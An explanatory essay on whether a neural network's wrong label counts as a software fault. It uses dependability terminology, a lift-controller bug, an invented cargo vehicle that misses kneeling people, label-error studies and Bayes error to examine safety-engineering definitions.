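# Whether a misclassifying neural network contains a software fault

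## Faults, failures and trained classifiers

A software fault, or defect, is a flaw in a program that can make it behave wrongly. System safety is the branch of engineering that tries to find and remove dangerous conditions in machines. Engineers in this field have long treated dangerous software behaviour as the result of design mistakes that disciplined work can find and remove. This approach is harder to apply to neural networks. A neural network is a program whose outputs depend on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure called training sets by fitting them to examples. Engineers use many of these networks as classifiers, which assign labels such as "person" or "vegetation" to images. A classifier can label a person as a bush even when all of its code runs as the programmers intended, and nobody may be able to identify a line of code or a weight as the mistake.

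A misclassification is an output label that differs from what the object really is. A safety engineer who finds one must decide whether a fault caused it, because the answer affects what goes into the safety records and what should be repaired. The vocabulary for that decision comes from research on dependable computing and predates today's classifiers.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a causal chain from fault to error to failure. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state of the system that may lead to a failure. The word "fault" refers to the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Faults that are currently producing errors are active, and all others are dormant.

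A small program shows the chain at work. Take a goods lift whose controller must refuse to move when the load is 1,000 kg or more, and whose scale reports whole kilograms. The programmer writes

`overloaded = (load > 1000)`

where the line should have read `load >= 1000`. On most trips this makes no difference. At 999 kg both versions give "false" and at 1,001 kg both give "true", so the fault is dormant. At exactly 1,000 kg the variable `overloaded` holds "false" when it ought to hold "true", and that wrong value is the error. If the controller then starts the motor, the lift moves with a load that it should have refused. That is the failure.

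The error may not cause a failure. If someone has left the door open, for example, a separate door switch keeps the motor off and the wrong value has no effect. Avižienis and colleagues list such redundancy, whether the designers intended it or not, as one of two factors that determine whether an error leads to a failure. The other is the system's behaviour, since the program may overwrite a wrong value before using it or never use it.

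The chain also has no natural end in either direction. The controller's failure is an external fault for any system that depends on it. Going backwards, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (2001), describe how a programmer's error leads to a failure to write the correct instruction, which leaves a dormant fault in the software. One could go on to ask what caused the programmer's error, and what caused that. Their answer is that "fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion". Where it stops depends on who is asking, and a maintenance engineer and a semiconductor physicist may name different causes for the same error. The definition includes the words "adjudged or hypothesized" because calling something the fault is partly a judgment that the search for causes can usefully end there.

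Avižienis and colleagues also define failure broadly, judging a system by what it is for, so a system can fail even when it meets its specification. If the lift's specification had mistakenly given the limit as 1,200 kg, a controller that followed the specification perfectly would still fail its users, and the fault would be in the specification.

Many people who work on software use "fault" in a narrower sense. In *The landscape of software failure cause models*, Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016) review 156 papers that model the causes of software failure and find that a large number discuss only defects in source code. They adapt a definition by Pretschner and colleagues on which a software fault is "a minimal set of code deviations from correct code" whose execution can bring about an error. "Minimal" means that every deviation in the set is necessary for the error to be possible. In the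 lift controller, the set contains only the missing equals sign. A misspelt comment on the same line would not be part of the fault, because correcting the spelling would not change how the lift behaves. The narrow definition requires a piece of code that deviates and a correct version to compare it with, and the lift controller has both.

Standards bodies use the same words for different links of the chain. The IEEE's glossary of software engineering terms, as excerpted in Earth System Modeling, defines an error as the difference between a computed value and the correct one. By that definition, a wrong label on an image is an error, whatever happened inside the program. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the vocabulary Khlaaf (2023) follows in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies "error" both to wrong states and to human actions that produce an incorrect result,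 and defines a fault as the manifestation of an error in software. An error in this vocabulary can therefore be a programmer's slip that comes before the fault. Feinbube and colleagues accordingly match the IEEE's "error" with Avižienis's "fault".

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) seems to reverse the order. Its online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines a *fault* (2015) as an inability to perform as required because of an internal state, and a note adds that a fault results from a failure. The disagreement is milder than it looks, because the note also allows a fault to come from a deficiency at an earlier stage, such as specification or design, and in Avižienis's scheme the failure of one component likewise causes a fault in the system around it. The 2004 definitions have a practical advantage for a safety engineer trying to explain a wrong label. They separate the cause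 of the wrong internal state, which is in doubt, from the state itself and from what the system delivered.

### Why software failures are systematic

Safety engineers divide failures into random and systematic ones. According to *Random Hardware Failure*, an entry from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, a random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A relay in the lift may burn out next week or in ten years, and engineers can only estimate how many relays in a thousand will burn out in a year. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), which takes its wording from the functional safety standard IEC 61508, ties a systematic failure "in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can eliminate. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015)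 adds that such a failure occurs consistently under particular conditions and that an engineer can reproduce it by deliberately applying them, although a reproducible failure is not always systematic.

Software has no parts that wear out. Littlewood, in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, calls it "pure design" and concludes that its unreliability always results from design faults. The wrong comparison in the lift controller was there when the lift went into service, and the lift will move every time the scale reads 1,000 kg. Fitting a new processor with the same program would not correct this, but adding one character to the program would correct it permanently. According to the IEC's note to Electropedia's *software failure* (2015), the failure will recur until someone removes the fault responsible.

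Chance still enters through the inputs. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* attributes the uncertainty to the operating environment. Nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive, so even systematic failures call for probabilities. Suppose that one trip in 2,000 carries exactly 1,000 kg. The lift then fails on one trip in 2,000, but that rate depends on the freight as much as on the program. If the warehouse starts to ship goods on pallets of exactly 500 kg, two to a trip, the lift will fail on every trip that carries them, even though the software is unchanged. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, finds the same combination in hardware, where a systematic failure has one definite cause but appears at a random time because an outside influence has to trigger it.

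Finding the fault can also be much harder than the lift example suggests. Avižienis and colleagues describe most of the faults that survive in large, complex software as elusive, because they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and external requests, and engineers struggle to reproduce them. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads wrongly access a shared variable at the same moment. The resulting failure is systematic, even though it looks like bad luck to a user, because the flaw that allows it was in the design from the start.

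These properties explain how safety standards treat software. If every failure comes from a fault that was present from the start, could have been found with enough work, and stays away once removed, it makes sense to require that work. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and would in any case not uncover the design problems that matter. Standards therefore prescribe analysis, verification and testing, and the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, for example, requires more of them for more critical software. Although a removed fault does not return, the repair can introduce a new one. Electropedia counts faults introduced during maintenance as software faults, alongside those introduced in specification, design and programming.

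### How training sets the weights

Unlike the programmer of the lift controller, the makers of a classifier do not write the rule that it follows. According to Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, the logic of traditional software is in the control flow that developers code, while in software built on deep learning (networks with many layers) a trained model determines the output. Training the model consists of repeating a few steps a very large number of times.

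People first collect images and give each one a reference label, which they will use to score the network. A simple classifier might have two labels, "person" and "vegetation".

Programmers then fix the form of the network. It consists of layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products and applies some simple fixed function to the sums. The brightness values of the image's pixels go in at one end, and one score per label comes out at the other. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With *s* for a score and *p* for the resulting number,

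*p*(person) = e^*s*(person) / (e^*s*(person) + e^*s*(vegetation)).

Scores of 1.20 for "person" and 2.05 for "vegetation" give about 0.30 and 0.70. The network outputs the label with the larger number, here "vegetation". Before training, the weights are more or less arbitrary, so the labels are no better than guesses.

The third ingredient is the loss, a single number that grows as the output gets further from the reference label. A common choice for classifiers is

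loss = −ln *p*(reference label).

If the image shows a person and its reference label is "person", the loss would be −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. If the network had given "person" a probability of 0.90, the loss would have been about 0.11.

Next comes the adjustment. For every weight the training program calculates the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly and the others stayed where they were. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

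new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

A weight of 0.80 with a slope of −0.5 and a step size of 0.1 becomes 0.85. The program updates all the weights at once, and there may be millions. It averages the loss over a batch of images before each step, then takes another batch, and goes through the whole collection many times. When the loss no longer falls by a useful amount, the developers stop training, freeze the weights and test the network on images not used in training.

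People choose the images, the reference labels, the layers, the loss and the step size, and they can get any of these wrong. But they never write a description of a person. Morovati and colleagues reproduce a sixteen-line training script that a puzzled developer had posted on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The script lists the layers, a loss and an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), but no line specifies what distinguishes one category from another. It does contain ordinary faults in its choice of loss and performance measure, and a programmer can correct those by editing the relevant lines.

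The network's final weights determine the rule it uses to separate people from plants. That rule may depend on the outline of a head and shoulders, or on something that often appeared with people in the training images, such as bare ground around their feet, since either can lower the loss. Training reduces the average loss over the training images, but it does not guarantee that the network will classify any particular one correctly, let alone an image from outside the training set.

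### The cargo vehicle

An invented example makes the engineer's problem concrete; the vehicle and all its figures are made up. An uncrewed cargo vehicle carries supplies along overgrown tracks. A camera watches the way ahead, and a trained network labels what is there. The vehicle stops for people and drives through vegetation, since a vehicle that stopped for every clump of tall grass would never arrive. Before the vehicle enters service, its developers test the network on 500 images with the reference label "person". The network labels 460 of them "person" and the other 40 "vegetation". The miss rate, the share of images showing a person that the network labels as something else, is

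40 / 500 = 0.08, or 8%.

Like the lift's one trip in 2,000, this figure depends on the inputs as well as the program. A different set of 500 people, in other clothes or light, could give a higher or lower figure. The test contains no images of vegetation, so it does not measure the opposite mistake, stopping for a bush.

The vehicle's developers work under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists a first amendment from September 2023. The standard defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or harm to the environment. For the cargo vehicle, the main concern is running someone over. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, such as the vehicle driving on towards a person in its path.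 A causal factor is one or several mechanisms that trigger the hazard. The 49 mandatory definitions in the 2012 text do not include "fault", "error" or "failure", so an engineer who wants to name a fault as the causal factor has to take the concept from another source.

If the engineer runs one of the 40 images through the network again, with the same pixels and weights, the network labels it "vegetation" again, just as the lift fails to detect 1,000 kg every time. An image classifier with frozen weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences between processors, so the non-determinism that Khlaaf attributes to machine-learning models is hardly the difficulty here.

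In the lift, that kind of regularity came from one character on one line of code. Morovati and colleagues observe that a mismatch between expected and actual output indicates a fault in traditional software, but that an incorrect classification does not necessarily indicate one. The cargo vehicle's code runs as written, and training reduced the loss as intended. Yet the network classified 40 of 500 people as something the vehicle could drive through. What, if anything, is the fault?

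## Deciding whether the wrong label was a failure

A failure is a departure from correct service, so identifying one requires first deciding what correct service would have been. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building software around trained models, asks, "Correct with regard to what?" Correct service for the cargo vehicle could be defined in at least four ways. The network might have to match the reference labels, recognise some minimum share of people, or do what its designers intended. Or the vehicle as a whole might have to stop for anyone in its path. A wrong label can be a failure under one requirement but not another. Before choosing a requirement, the engineer has to check that the label really was wrong.

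### Checking the reference labels

The test shows only that 40 of the network's labels differ from the labels that people gave. The engineer therefore looks at the 40 images again and finds that nine of them show a stump or a clump of grass and no person at all. In those nine the labellers made the mistake, and the network's "vegetation" was right. Taking them out of both counts leaves

(40 − 9) / (500 − 9) = 31 / 491 ≈ 0.063, or 6.3%.

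Wrong labels tend to be more common among the images a classifier misses, so nine among 40 images is less surprising than it may seem. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 categories. People have twice relabelled its 50,000 validation images, which developers use to check networks after training. Guo treated the newer labels, ReImageNet, described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), as correct. By that standard, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share rose to 28% among the images that ResNet-50, a well-known classifier, missed, and to 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in one group missed.

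Wrongly labelled images are overrepresented among a classifier's recorded misses because a classifier that labels such an image correctly is scored as wrong. ResNet-50 missed about a quarter of all the images, which on Guo's figures works out at roughly six in ten of the wrongly labelled images and two in ten of the others. Cleaner test sets show the same pattern. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, only 0.8% of the labels disagree with the most common human answer, yet 7 of the 13 images that one group of classifiers persistently missed had wrong labels.

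In street scenes, which are closer to the vehicle's work, the most common labelling mistake is instead a missing label. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four datasets, including the street scenes of KITTI and Cityscapes. Between 0.1% and 2.6% of the original labels gave the wrong category, while unlabelled objects were far more common. Some labels also mark objects that are not there. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a manual check of 97 KITTI images that removed 41 labels, six of them for pedestrians, and added 430.

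Unlabelled people are the greater worry for the cargo vehicle. In 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports another 228 pedestrians with no label, although the number depends heavily on how small and how doubtful a possible person can be and still be counted. A test made up of images labelled "person" leaves out anyone the labellers overlooked. Penquitt and colleagues found that the overlooked objects were mainly small, partly hidden or crowded together. A network probably misses such people more often too, so the vehicle's true miss rate may be higher than 6.3%.

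Rechecking only the misses also biases the result in the network's favour, because it can remove misses but never add any. Guo rescored the best of 103 classifiers on part of a difficult test set derived from ImageNet, using only the categories that the relabellers had found in each image. The correction turned 26% of its misses into hits but also 13% of its hits into misses, and its accuracy rose by just one percentage point. Some of the vehicle's 460 hits may likewise show no person. If ten of them showed no one, removing them would make the miss rate 31/481, or 6.4%. The rate would change little, but checking the hits would also reveal ten cases in which the network and the labellers made the same mistake.

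Looking at an image again does not always settle what it shows. The two relabellings of ImageNet disagree about whether the original label was right for 14% of the images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that about 5% of the images in a relabelled part of ImageNet have no correct label among the available categories. Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 opinions on each object and recorded how those opinions were split. They also found that in some collections annotators tended to confirm whatever category the task proposed. The engineer would do well to have several people label the 40 images without knowing the reference label or the network's answer.

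### Counting every misclassification as a failure

The remaining 31 images show people whom the network labelled as vegetation. The four requirements give different verdicts on them.

| Requirement | Verdict on one of the 31 images | Verdict on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label matches the corrected reference label | Failure | 31 failures in 491 tests |
| The network recognises at least 90% of people | None, since the requirement concerns the whole set | Met, at 93.7% |
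| The network does what its designers intended | Failure, if they had such people in mind | Depends on how many misses they would have accepted |
| The vehicle stops for anyone in its path | Failure if the vehicle drives on | A test on stored images cannot settle it |

Matching the labels is the strictest of these requirements for the network, and some reliability engineers use it as a matter of course. "A misclassification is a failure", writes Guerriero (2020), in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, where a misclassification means any label other than the expected one. Reliability is then

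R = 1 − F / T,

with *F* for the number of failed tests and *T* for the number of tests. The cargo vehicle's network scores 1 − 31/491, or about 0.937. This practice lets engineers carry over a calculation that they already use for other software, and it needs no debate about what anyone was hoping for.

It does need a right answer for every test, and in operation nobody supplies one. Testers call this the oracle problem. Guerriero tested two automatic substitutes on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Scoring with the true labels put the network's reliability at about 0.96. A set of rules drawn partly from the training data put it at about 0.92, because the rules counted some correct answers as failures. A majority vote between the network and two others put it at about 0.985, because a wrong answer passed whenever most of the networks gave it. The number of failures counted therefore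 depended on who or what supplied the answers, as it did with the nine mislabelled images.

Another weakness is that the practice treats all misses alike, so missing somebody far off to the side of the track counts as much as missing somebody lying on it. The practice also requires perfection from the network, which its developers never expected.

### The trained model as a specification

Kästner rejects that standard. In ordinary software, Kästner argues, a specification determines the right output for each input, so one wrong output is a bug even if nobody thinks it worth fixing. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write such a specification. For example, no one can define a picture of a person in terms of pixel values. Kästner therefore concludes in the lecture slides *Model Quality*, "A wrong prediction is not necessarily a bug". The textbook advises readers to avoid the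 term "model bug".

The argument relies on a distinction between verification, which checks a program against its specification, and validation, which checks whether the program or the specification meets users' needs. Kästner's example is a function that returns the next day's date in the Gregorian calendar. The function fails verification if it returns the wrong date. If it works perfectly but the customer needed the Hebrew calendar, the code is correct and the specification is wrong.

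Kästner's 2020 blog post "Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering" puts a trained model on the specification's side of this line. Kästner has called the idea "my pet theory". A requirements engineer interviews users and works out rules that suit their needs, and training similarly produces rules that suit a set of examples. Standard tools then turn the result into running software, with little room for coding mistakes. The trained model can thus count as "a specification derived from data", to be judged by whether it fits its purpose. An unrepresentative set of training images resembles a round of interviews that left out half the users. Validation is harder for a trained network, however, because people struggle to read it, whereas users can read a written specification and object to it.

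Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, identify the same gap in terms of MIL-STD-882E. The developers' choice of data and training objective defines the specification only indirectly, and Kroll and Berzins ask what an engineer should "validate or verify against" when there is no explicit specification. Kästner is more optimistic about validation, since users still have needs even when nobody can turn them into rules about pixels.

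This view explains why a wrong label need not point to badly written code, but it doesn't imply that nothing failed. A system that follows a wrong specification can still fail, like the lift with the 1,200 kg limit. If the trained network is a specification, then one that labels people as vegetation is a poor specification, and a vehicle that acts on it can fail its users. The specification is also missing only at the level of pixels, because anyone can write down that the vehicle must stop for people. Wu and Kästner (2024) acknowledge in *Model Correctness and Accuracy* that the contrast with ordinary software is a matter of degree, since software engineers rarely establish correctness either and often settle for "good enough".

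### What the designers intended

If no one has written down a requirement, the designers' intention might serve as one. Petricek (2017), in *Miscomputation in software*, explores this through an imagined class that discusses whether some Google Translate results were errors in the everyday sense. In January 2016, when translating from Ukrainian into Russian, Google Translate began to turn "Russia" into "Mordor", the enemy's land in *The Lord of the Rings*. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, became "sad little horse". The translations mirrored language that some Ukrainians had used since Moscow annexed Crimea in 2014.

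A pupil called Tau, who believes in mathematical proof, says the wrong label was not a failure, because the software followed the specification of its learning algorithms. Alpha replies that this would be true only if the specification was to run a neural network on text from the Ukrainian internet, which seems unlikely. Omega suggests that the real specification must have been to translate well and accurately. Tau dismisses that as "more of a marketing slogan than a specification".

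The teacher then asks how Google fixed the problem. Beta reasons that if Google removed the offending text from the training data, nothing was wrong with the program itself, because the data were only an input. But if Google had to change the algorithm, Beta thinks somebody had made a mistake in thinking through the specification. Epsilon finds it strange that the verdict should depend on the repair.

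Epsilon has a point, because the cargo vehicle's developers might respond to the 31 misses by adding training images or changing the loss, but neither would change what the network did in the test. The engineer also needs to know whether the misses were failures before choosing a repair. Tau's position is even less useful for safety, because it implies that a network could never fail if training lowered the loss as instructed, whatever the vehicle ran into.

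Intention works better in the easy cases, since the designers obviously wanted the network to label people as people. It helps less with someone lying under a camouflage net, a case they may never have considered, and it does not settle how many misses they would have accepted. Epsilon remarks that people could recognise "Mordor" as a bad translation only once it had appeared, so a specification has to grow as new cases turn up. This is a poor way to discover requirements for a vehicle that can kill someone. The practice of writing requirements down beforehand is still new for trained models. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) proposes a framework because engineers still need a systematic process for it.

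### Rates and events

A rate is the easiest requirement to write down. Suppose the customer requires the network to recognise at least 90% of people. It recognised 460 of 500 (92%) by the original labels and 460 of 491 (93.7%) by the corrected ones, so it passes either way. But if the images are a random sample of what the vehicle will meet, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 94% with the original labels and from about 91% to 96% with the corrected ones. Only the corrected figures give good evidence that the network would recognise more than 90% of people in other images of the same kind.

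A network that meets its required rate has not failed under its contract, because the customer agreed in advance to tolerate misses like these 31. Each miss can still be a failure, since the rate applies to a collection of images and no single image can meet or break it. Calculating the rate also requires someone to judge each label right or wrong. Similarly, a buyer of the lift's relays may accept that five in a thousand will burn out within a year, but a relay that burns out has failed even when the batch stays within the limit.

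The rate also doesn't show which people the network misses. A 90% requirement permits 49 misses in 491 images. If the test contained 49 images of people lying down, the network could miss all of them and still pass.

The test also measures misses per image, while the vehicle's camera takes many pictures as it approaches a person. If misses in successive pictures were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.063³, or about 1 in 4,000. But successive pictures show the same person in the same clothes against the same grass, so whatever led to the first miss may well lead to the next two. In the worst case, the chance of missing the person in all three would still be about 1 in 16, and a miss rate of 6.3% per image is compatible with either figure.

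Safety requirements concern whole systems and events, such as a mishap in which the vehicle runs into a person. Suppose that the network gives the same wrong output in three situations, labelling a person ahead as vegetation. If the vehicle is parked, nothing happens. If a separate obstacle sensor stops the vehicle in time, the wrong label was an error inside the vehicle that did not make the vehicle fail, much as the lift's door switch made a wrong value harmless. If the vehicle drives on towards the person, it has failed, despite the network's 93.7%.

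No engineer can promise that a vehicle will never hit anyone, so we still need a probability, but it should be the probability of an event, such as a collision in a thousand hours of driving. That probability depends on the network and also on the vehicle's speed, its other sensors and how often people use the track. A collision is still not correct service, even if engineers accept a small probability of one.

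Kästner's view is compatible with this. In the textbook, Kästner advises designing systems that can tolerate some wrong answers from a model, and notes that engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable components. Kroll and Berzins describe a more ambitious approach, in which engineers set bounds and show that anything the model learns within them is safe, but they warn that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate.

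The developers ran the test on stored pictures, so none of the 31 wrong labels caused a vehicle failure. On the track, each could make the vehicle hit a person if nothing else stopped it. The engineer therefore treats all 31 as potential causes of a vehicle failure, even though the network meets its required rate, and has to ask what fault, if any, caused them.

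## Whether the definitions of a fault cover trained weights

One of the 31 missed people is kneeling in tall grass on the track. The network scored this image 1.20 for "person" and 2.05 for "vegetation", so it labelled the person "vegetation". Engineers and philosophers offer four explanations for such a miss. Some blame the trained weights, and some blame the work that produced them, such as the choice of training images. Others argue that a trained network will miss some people even if nobody has made a mistake. Car safety engineers use the term "functional insufficiency" for a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken or departed from its design.

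Part of the disagreement is over the word "fault". But the explanations also differ in practice, because an engineer would look for something different under each one.

### Blaming the weights

Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the adjudged or hypothesised cause of an error, and the weights seem to fit that definition. The error is the wrong internal state in which "vegetation" has the higher score. If the image file is intact and the code does its arithmetic correctly, only the weights can explain why these pixels produced those scores. Like a dormant design fault, the weights were in place before the network received the image, and the miss recurs whenever the network receives the same pixels.

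ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), comes close to this view. According to its introduction, if the training data do not cover important cases, "the derived models are incorrect".

The trouble is that the same argument works for any wrong label from any network. Weights help to determine every output, so anyone who blames them is bound to be right. The claim is then true by definition, and it does not tell the engineer what to remove. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that only two values, 1.0 and 2.0, feed into the score for "person", and that their weights are 0.20 and 0.50:

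0.20 × 1.0 + 0.50 × 2.0 = 1.20.

Raising the first weight to 1.10 would bring the score to 2.10 and correct the label. Raising the second weight to 0.95 or lowering the weights used for the "vegetation" score would also correct the label. Nothing in the image shows which weight was wrong. Each change would alter the scores of other images too, and might make the network label some bushes as people.

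The narrower definition of a fault, as a minimal set of deviations from correct code, doesn't help either, because there is no correct set of weights to compare with. The engineer could compare the vehicle's network with a better one, but this might reveal a million deviations, and a different million if the engineer chose another better network. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that training can produce different results even from the same training set, and that two networks may behave alike while differing greatly in structure.

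Still, blaming the weights tells the engineer something, because it rules out other causes. The engineer can run the same weights on another computer and check that the weights in the vehicle match the ones the developers froze. If a damaged memory chip has altered a weight, the fault really is in the weights, and the engineer can repair it by copying back the frozen file, which is the correct version. Salay and colleagues give a similar example, a neuron (one of a network's small calculating units) that randomly changes its connections during operation. They regard this as a conventional fault in the software that runs the network.

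The cargo vehicle's weights match the frozen file, so blaming them means little more than that nothing is wrong with the hardware, the code or the image. The engineer could try to narrow the blame to a few weights, as some researchers have attempted, or ask how the weights got these values.

### Blaming the way people built the network

Salay and colleagues examined ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to see what would have to change if car makers used machine learning. The standard requires engineers to list possible faults and work out which could lead to harmful failures. Salay and colleagues conclude that machine learning adds new places for faults in development: the network's topology (its layers and connections), the learning algorithm and the training set.

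This is a natural extension of how engineers treat other software, because people choose the layers, the algorithm and the images, and can inspect and change those choices. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) reaches much the same position from philosophy. It argues that nobody should judge a trained model in isolation, because its function emerged from training, and it therefore treats the training sample, the training program and the resulting model as one system. Anything wrong with the sample or the training program then counts as a design error. A training set with no images of kneeling people would be an example.

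Salay and colleagues also claim that failure analysis need not change. They argue that a fault in machine learning can only raise the error rate of the finished component, so it can cause only one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. They conclude that the standard's existing recommendations apply, because most software failures already take that form.

The claim holds when an engineer reasons forwards, from failure to harm. A vehicle that receives "vegetation" instead of "person" will drive on, whether a programmer wrote the detector or a training program produced it. Reasoning backwards, from a failure to its cause, is harder with the network. When the lift's controller refuses 1,001 kg but accepts 1,000 kg, an engineer can trace the failure directly to the comparison in the code. If better training images would have cut the network's misses from 31 to 25, the faulty training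 set accounts for a net six misses, but nothing identifies which six. The better network might even miss a few people whom the present one recognises.

Salay and colleagues say that engineers must assume a machine-learning component will fail periodically. If so, a failure is weaker evidence of a fault than it is in ordinary software. Their claim holds for the effects of a wrong label, but not for diagnosing one.

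A more general problem with this explanation is that a critic can always give it in hindsight. If a network misses somebody in a red raincoat, the critic can say that the training set needed more people in red raincoats. Blaming the training set in this way is true by definition, just as blaming the weights is.

Developers can resolve this problem by comparing the training set with requirements written beforehand. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers fully specify what a component should do and then verify each stage of the design against its specification. Salay and colleagues argue that a training set cannot replace such a specification, because it is necessarily incomplete. But they also point out that engineers can write proper requirements at some levels of development. The top level has a requirement such as "identify pedestrians". At a lower level, developers can specify what data they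 need and then check the data they have gathered against that specification.

Suppose the cargo vehicle's data requirements specify 2,000 images of people kneeling or lying down, and the training set contains 150. The training set then departs from its specification, which is a fault in the strictest sense. If the requirements don't mention posture, the fault may be in the requirements, like the mistaken limit of 1,200 kg in the lift's specification. The engineer would need a reason to think the developers should have included posture, beyond the fact that the network missed someone kneeling.

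If the data met a sensible requirement, the developers trained the network competently and it still missed the person, this explanation does little to explain the error. Salay and colleagues accept that such cases may arise. They suggest that recognising pedestrians may be impossible to specify completely, citing evidence that rules capture human categories only in part and that people also need examples. A partial rule, such as one that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, can filter out some false detections, but it would not help the vehicle find someone in the grass.

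### Whether every deviation is a design error

Some philosophers would still insist that there was a mistake in the design. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes a type of artefact, such as a model of car, from its tokens, the individual cars. A token "dysfunctions" if it is less reliable or effective than people can justifiably expect of its type, like an old windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. A token "misfunctions" if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect that normal tokens of its type don't have.

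Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program can neither dysfunction, by failing to do what it is supposed to do, nor misfunction, by producing unwanted side effects. All copies share one design, so one copy can be worse than the rest only if the hardware running it is at fault. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes `x + y` instead of `x * y`, every copy will add. Floridi and colleagues say that each copy works correctly for the program as written, and that the mistake is the designer's. They attribute what people call software malfunctions to design errors or hardware failures. They allow that a whole type of software can misfunction in a loose sense, if it has a side effect that a similar type lacks, but they trace this to design as well.

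Part of this argument also applies to trained networks. If ten cargo vehicles run the same network and only one misses a person in a stored image, the engineer should examine that vehicle's hardware. If all ten miss the person, repairing one vehicle will not help.

It is harder to say whether "design error" is the right name for the second case. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) reject two assumptions behind the argument, that software engineers have complete control over what a machine does and that nothing outside the software matters except the hardware. They argue that software has become too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault, and that many people's activities now affect how it is created and run. They conclude that software can perform badly without a design error or a hardware failure.

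A bug in the online game *EVE Online* shows why the assumptions matter. Thorsteinsson (2007), in *About the boot.ini issue*, reported for the developer that an upgrade released on 5 December 2007 was deleting boot.ini, a file that Windows needed to start, and some computers could not restart. Floridi and colleagues trace the problem to the game's design, which gave a game file the same name as the Windows file. According to Buda and colleagues, de Haas and Houkes's account ends up blaming the engineers of Windows for letting the game delete such a file, which Buda and colleagues see as passing responsibility from one group of software engineers to another. But de Haas and Houkes can accept that, since they hold that questions about what failed, and why, generally have no single clear answer. Avižienis and colleagues had already observed that where the search for a cause stops depends on who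 is asking.

The point about complexity is weaker than it looks, because a fault may still exist even if no technique can find every fault. The engineers may simply be less to blame for missing it. Trained networks provide a better argument against complete control. The programmer who wrote `x + y` chose the wrong operator, but nobody chose the rule the network uses to separate people from grass, and training it again on the same images could produce a different rule. Every copy of the cargo vehicle's network will miss the kneeling person, and only a change to the network or the vehicle will help, but that doesn't mean a designer made a wrong decision.

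### Expecting some mistakes

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, agree with Morovati and colleagues that a network's failures "do not necessarily imply the presence of a bug".

Besides errors of design, Buda and colleagues' classification includes errors of prediction, in which the predicted label differs from the true one. They consider prediction errors inevitable in machine learning for several reasons. One is that a network learns from a limited set of examples, so it only approximates the rule its developers want.

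Another is that the input may not contain enough information to settle the right label. Statisticians call the resulting minimum error rate the irreducible error or Bayes error. It is the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve, even one that knew exactly how likely each label was for each input. Suppose that a camera is so poor that everything it records looks like one of three things, and that 1,000 of its pictures contain the following:

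| What the camera records | People | Vegetation | Best label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear figure | 440 | 0 | Person | 0 |
| Upright blur | 45 | 15 | Person | 15 |
| Low blur | 15 | 485 | Vegetation | 15 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | | 30 |

Pictures in the same row are identical, so a classifier with fixed weights has to give them all the same label. The best it can do is to choose the more common label in each row, which makes it wrong 30 times in 1,000. The Bayes error is 3%. In general, it is the average over all inputs of

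1 − *p*(most likely label).

Here that is 0 for the clear figures, 0.25 for the 60 upright blurs and 0.03 for the 500 low blurs, which gives (0 + 15 + 15) / 1,000 = 0.03. Neither more training images nor a larger network would reduce it.

"Irreducible" is a misleading word for a safety engineer, however, because it applies to the total number of wrong labels, which counts a miss and a needless stop equally. Labelling every low blur "vegetation" misses 15 people, while labelling every one "person" misses nobody but causes 485 needless stops. The second choice is better if missing one person is worse than about 32 needless stops (485 / 15 ≈ 32), and most people would say it is much worse. Somebody has to decide how to weigh the two mistakes, and they can decide badly. The cargo vehicle's network treats the mistakes as equally bad because it simply chooses the label with the higher probability.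 It gave the kneeling person a 30% probability of being a person, and developers could have written code that stops the vehicle at 10%.

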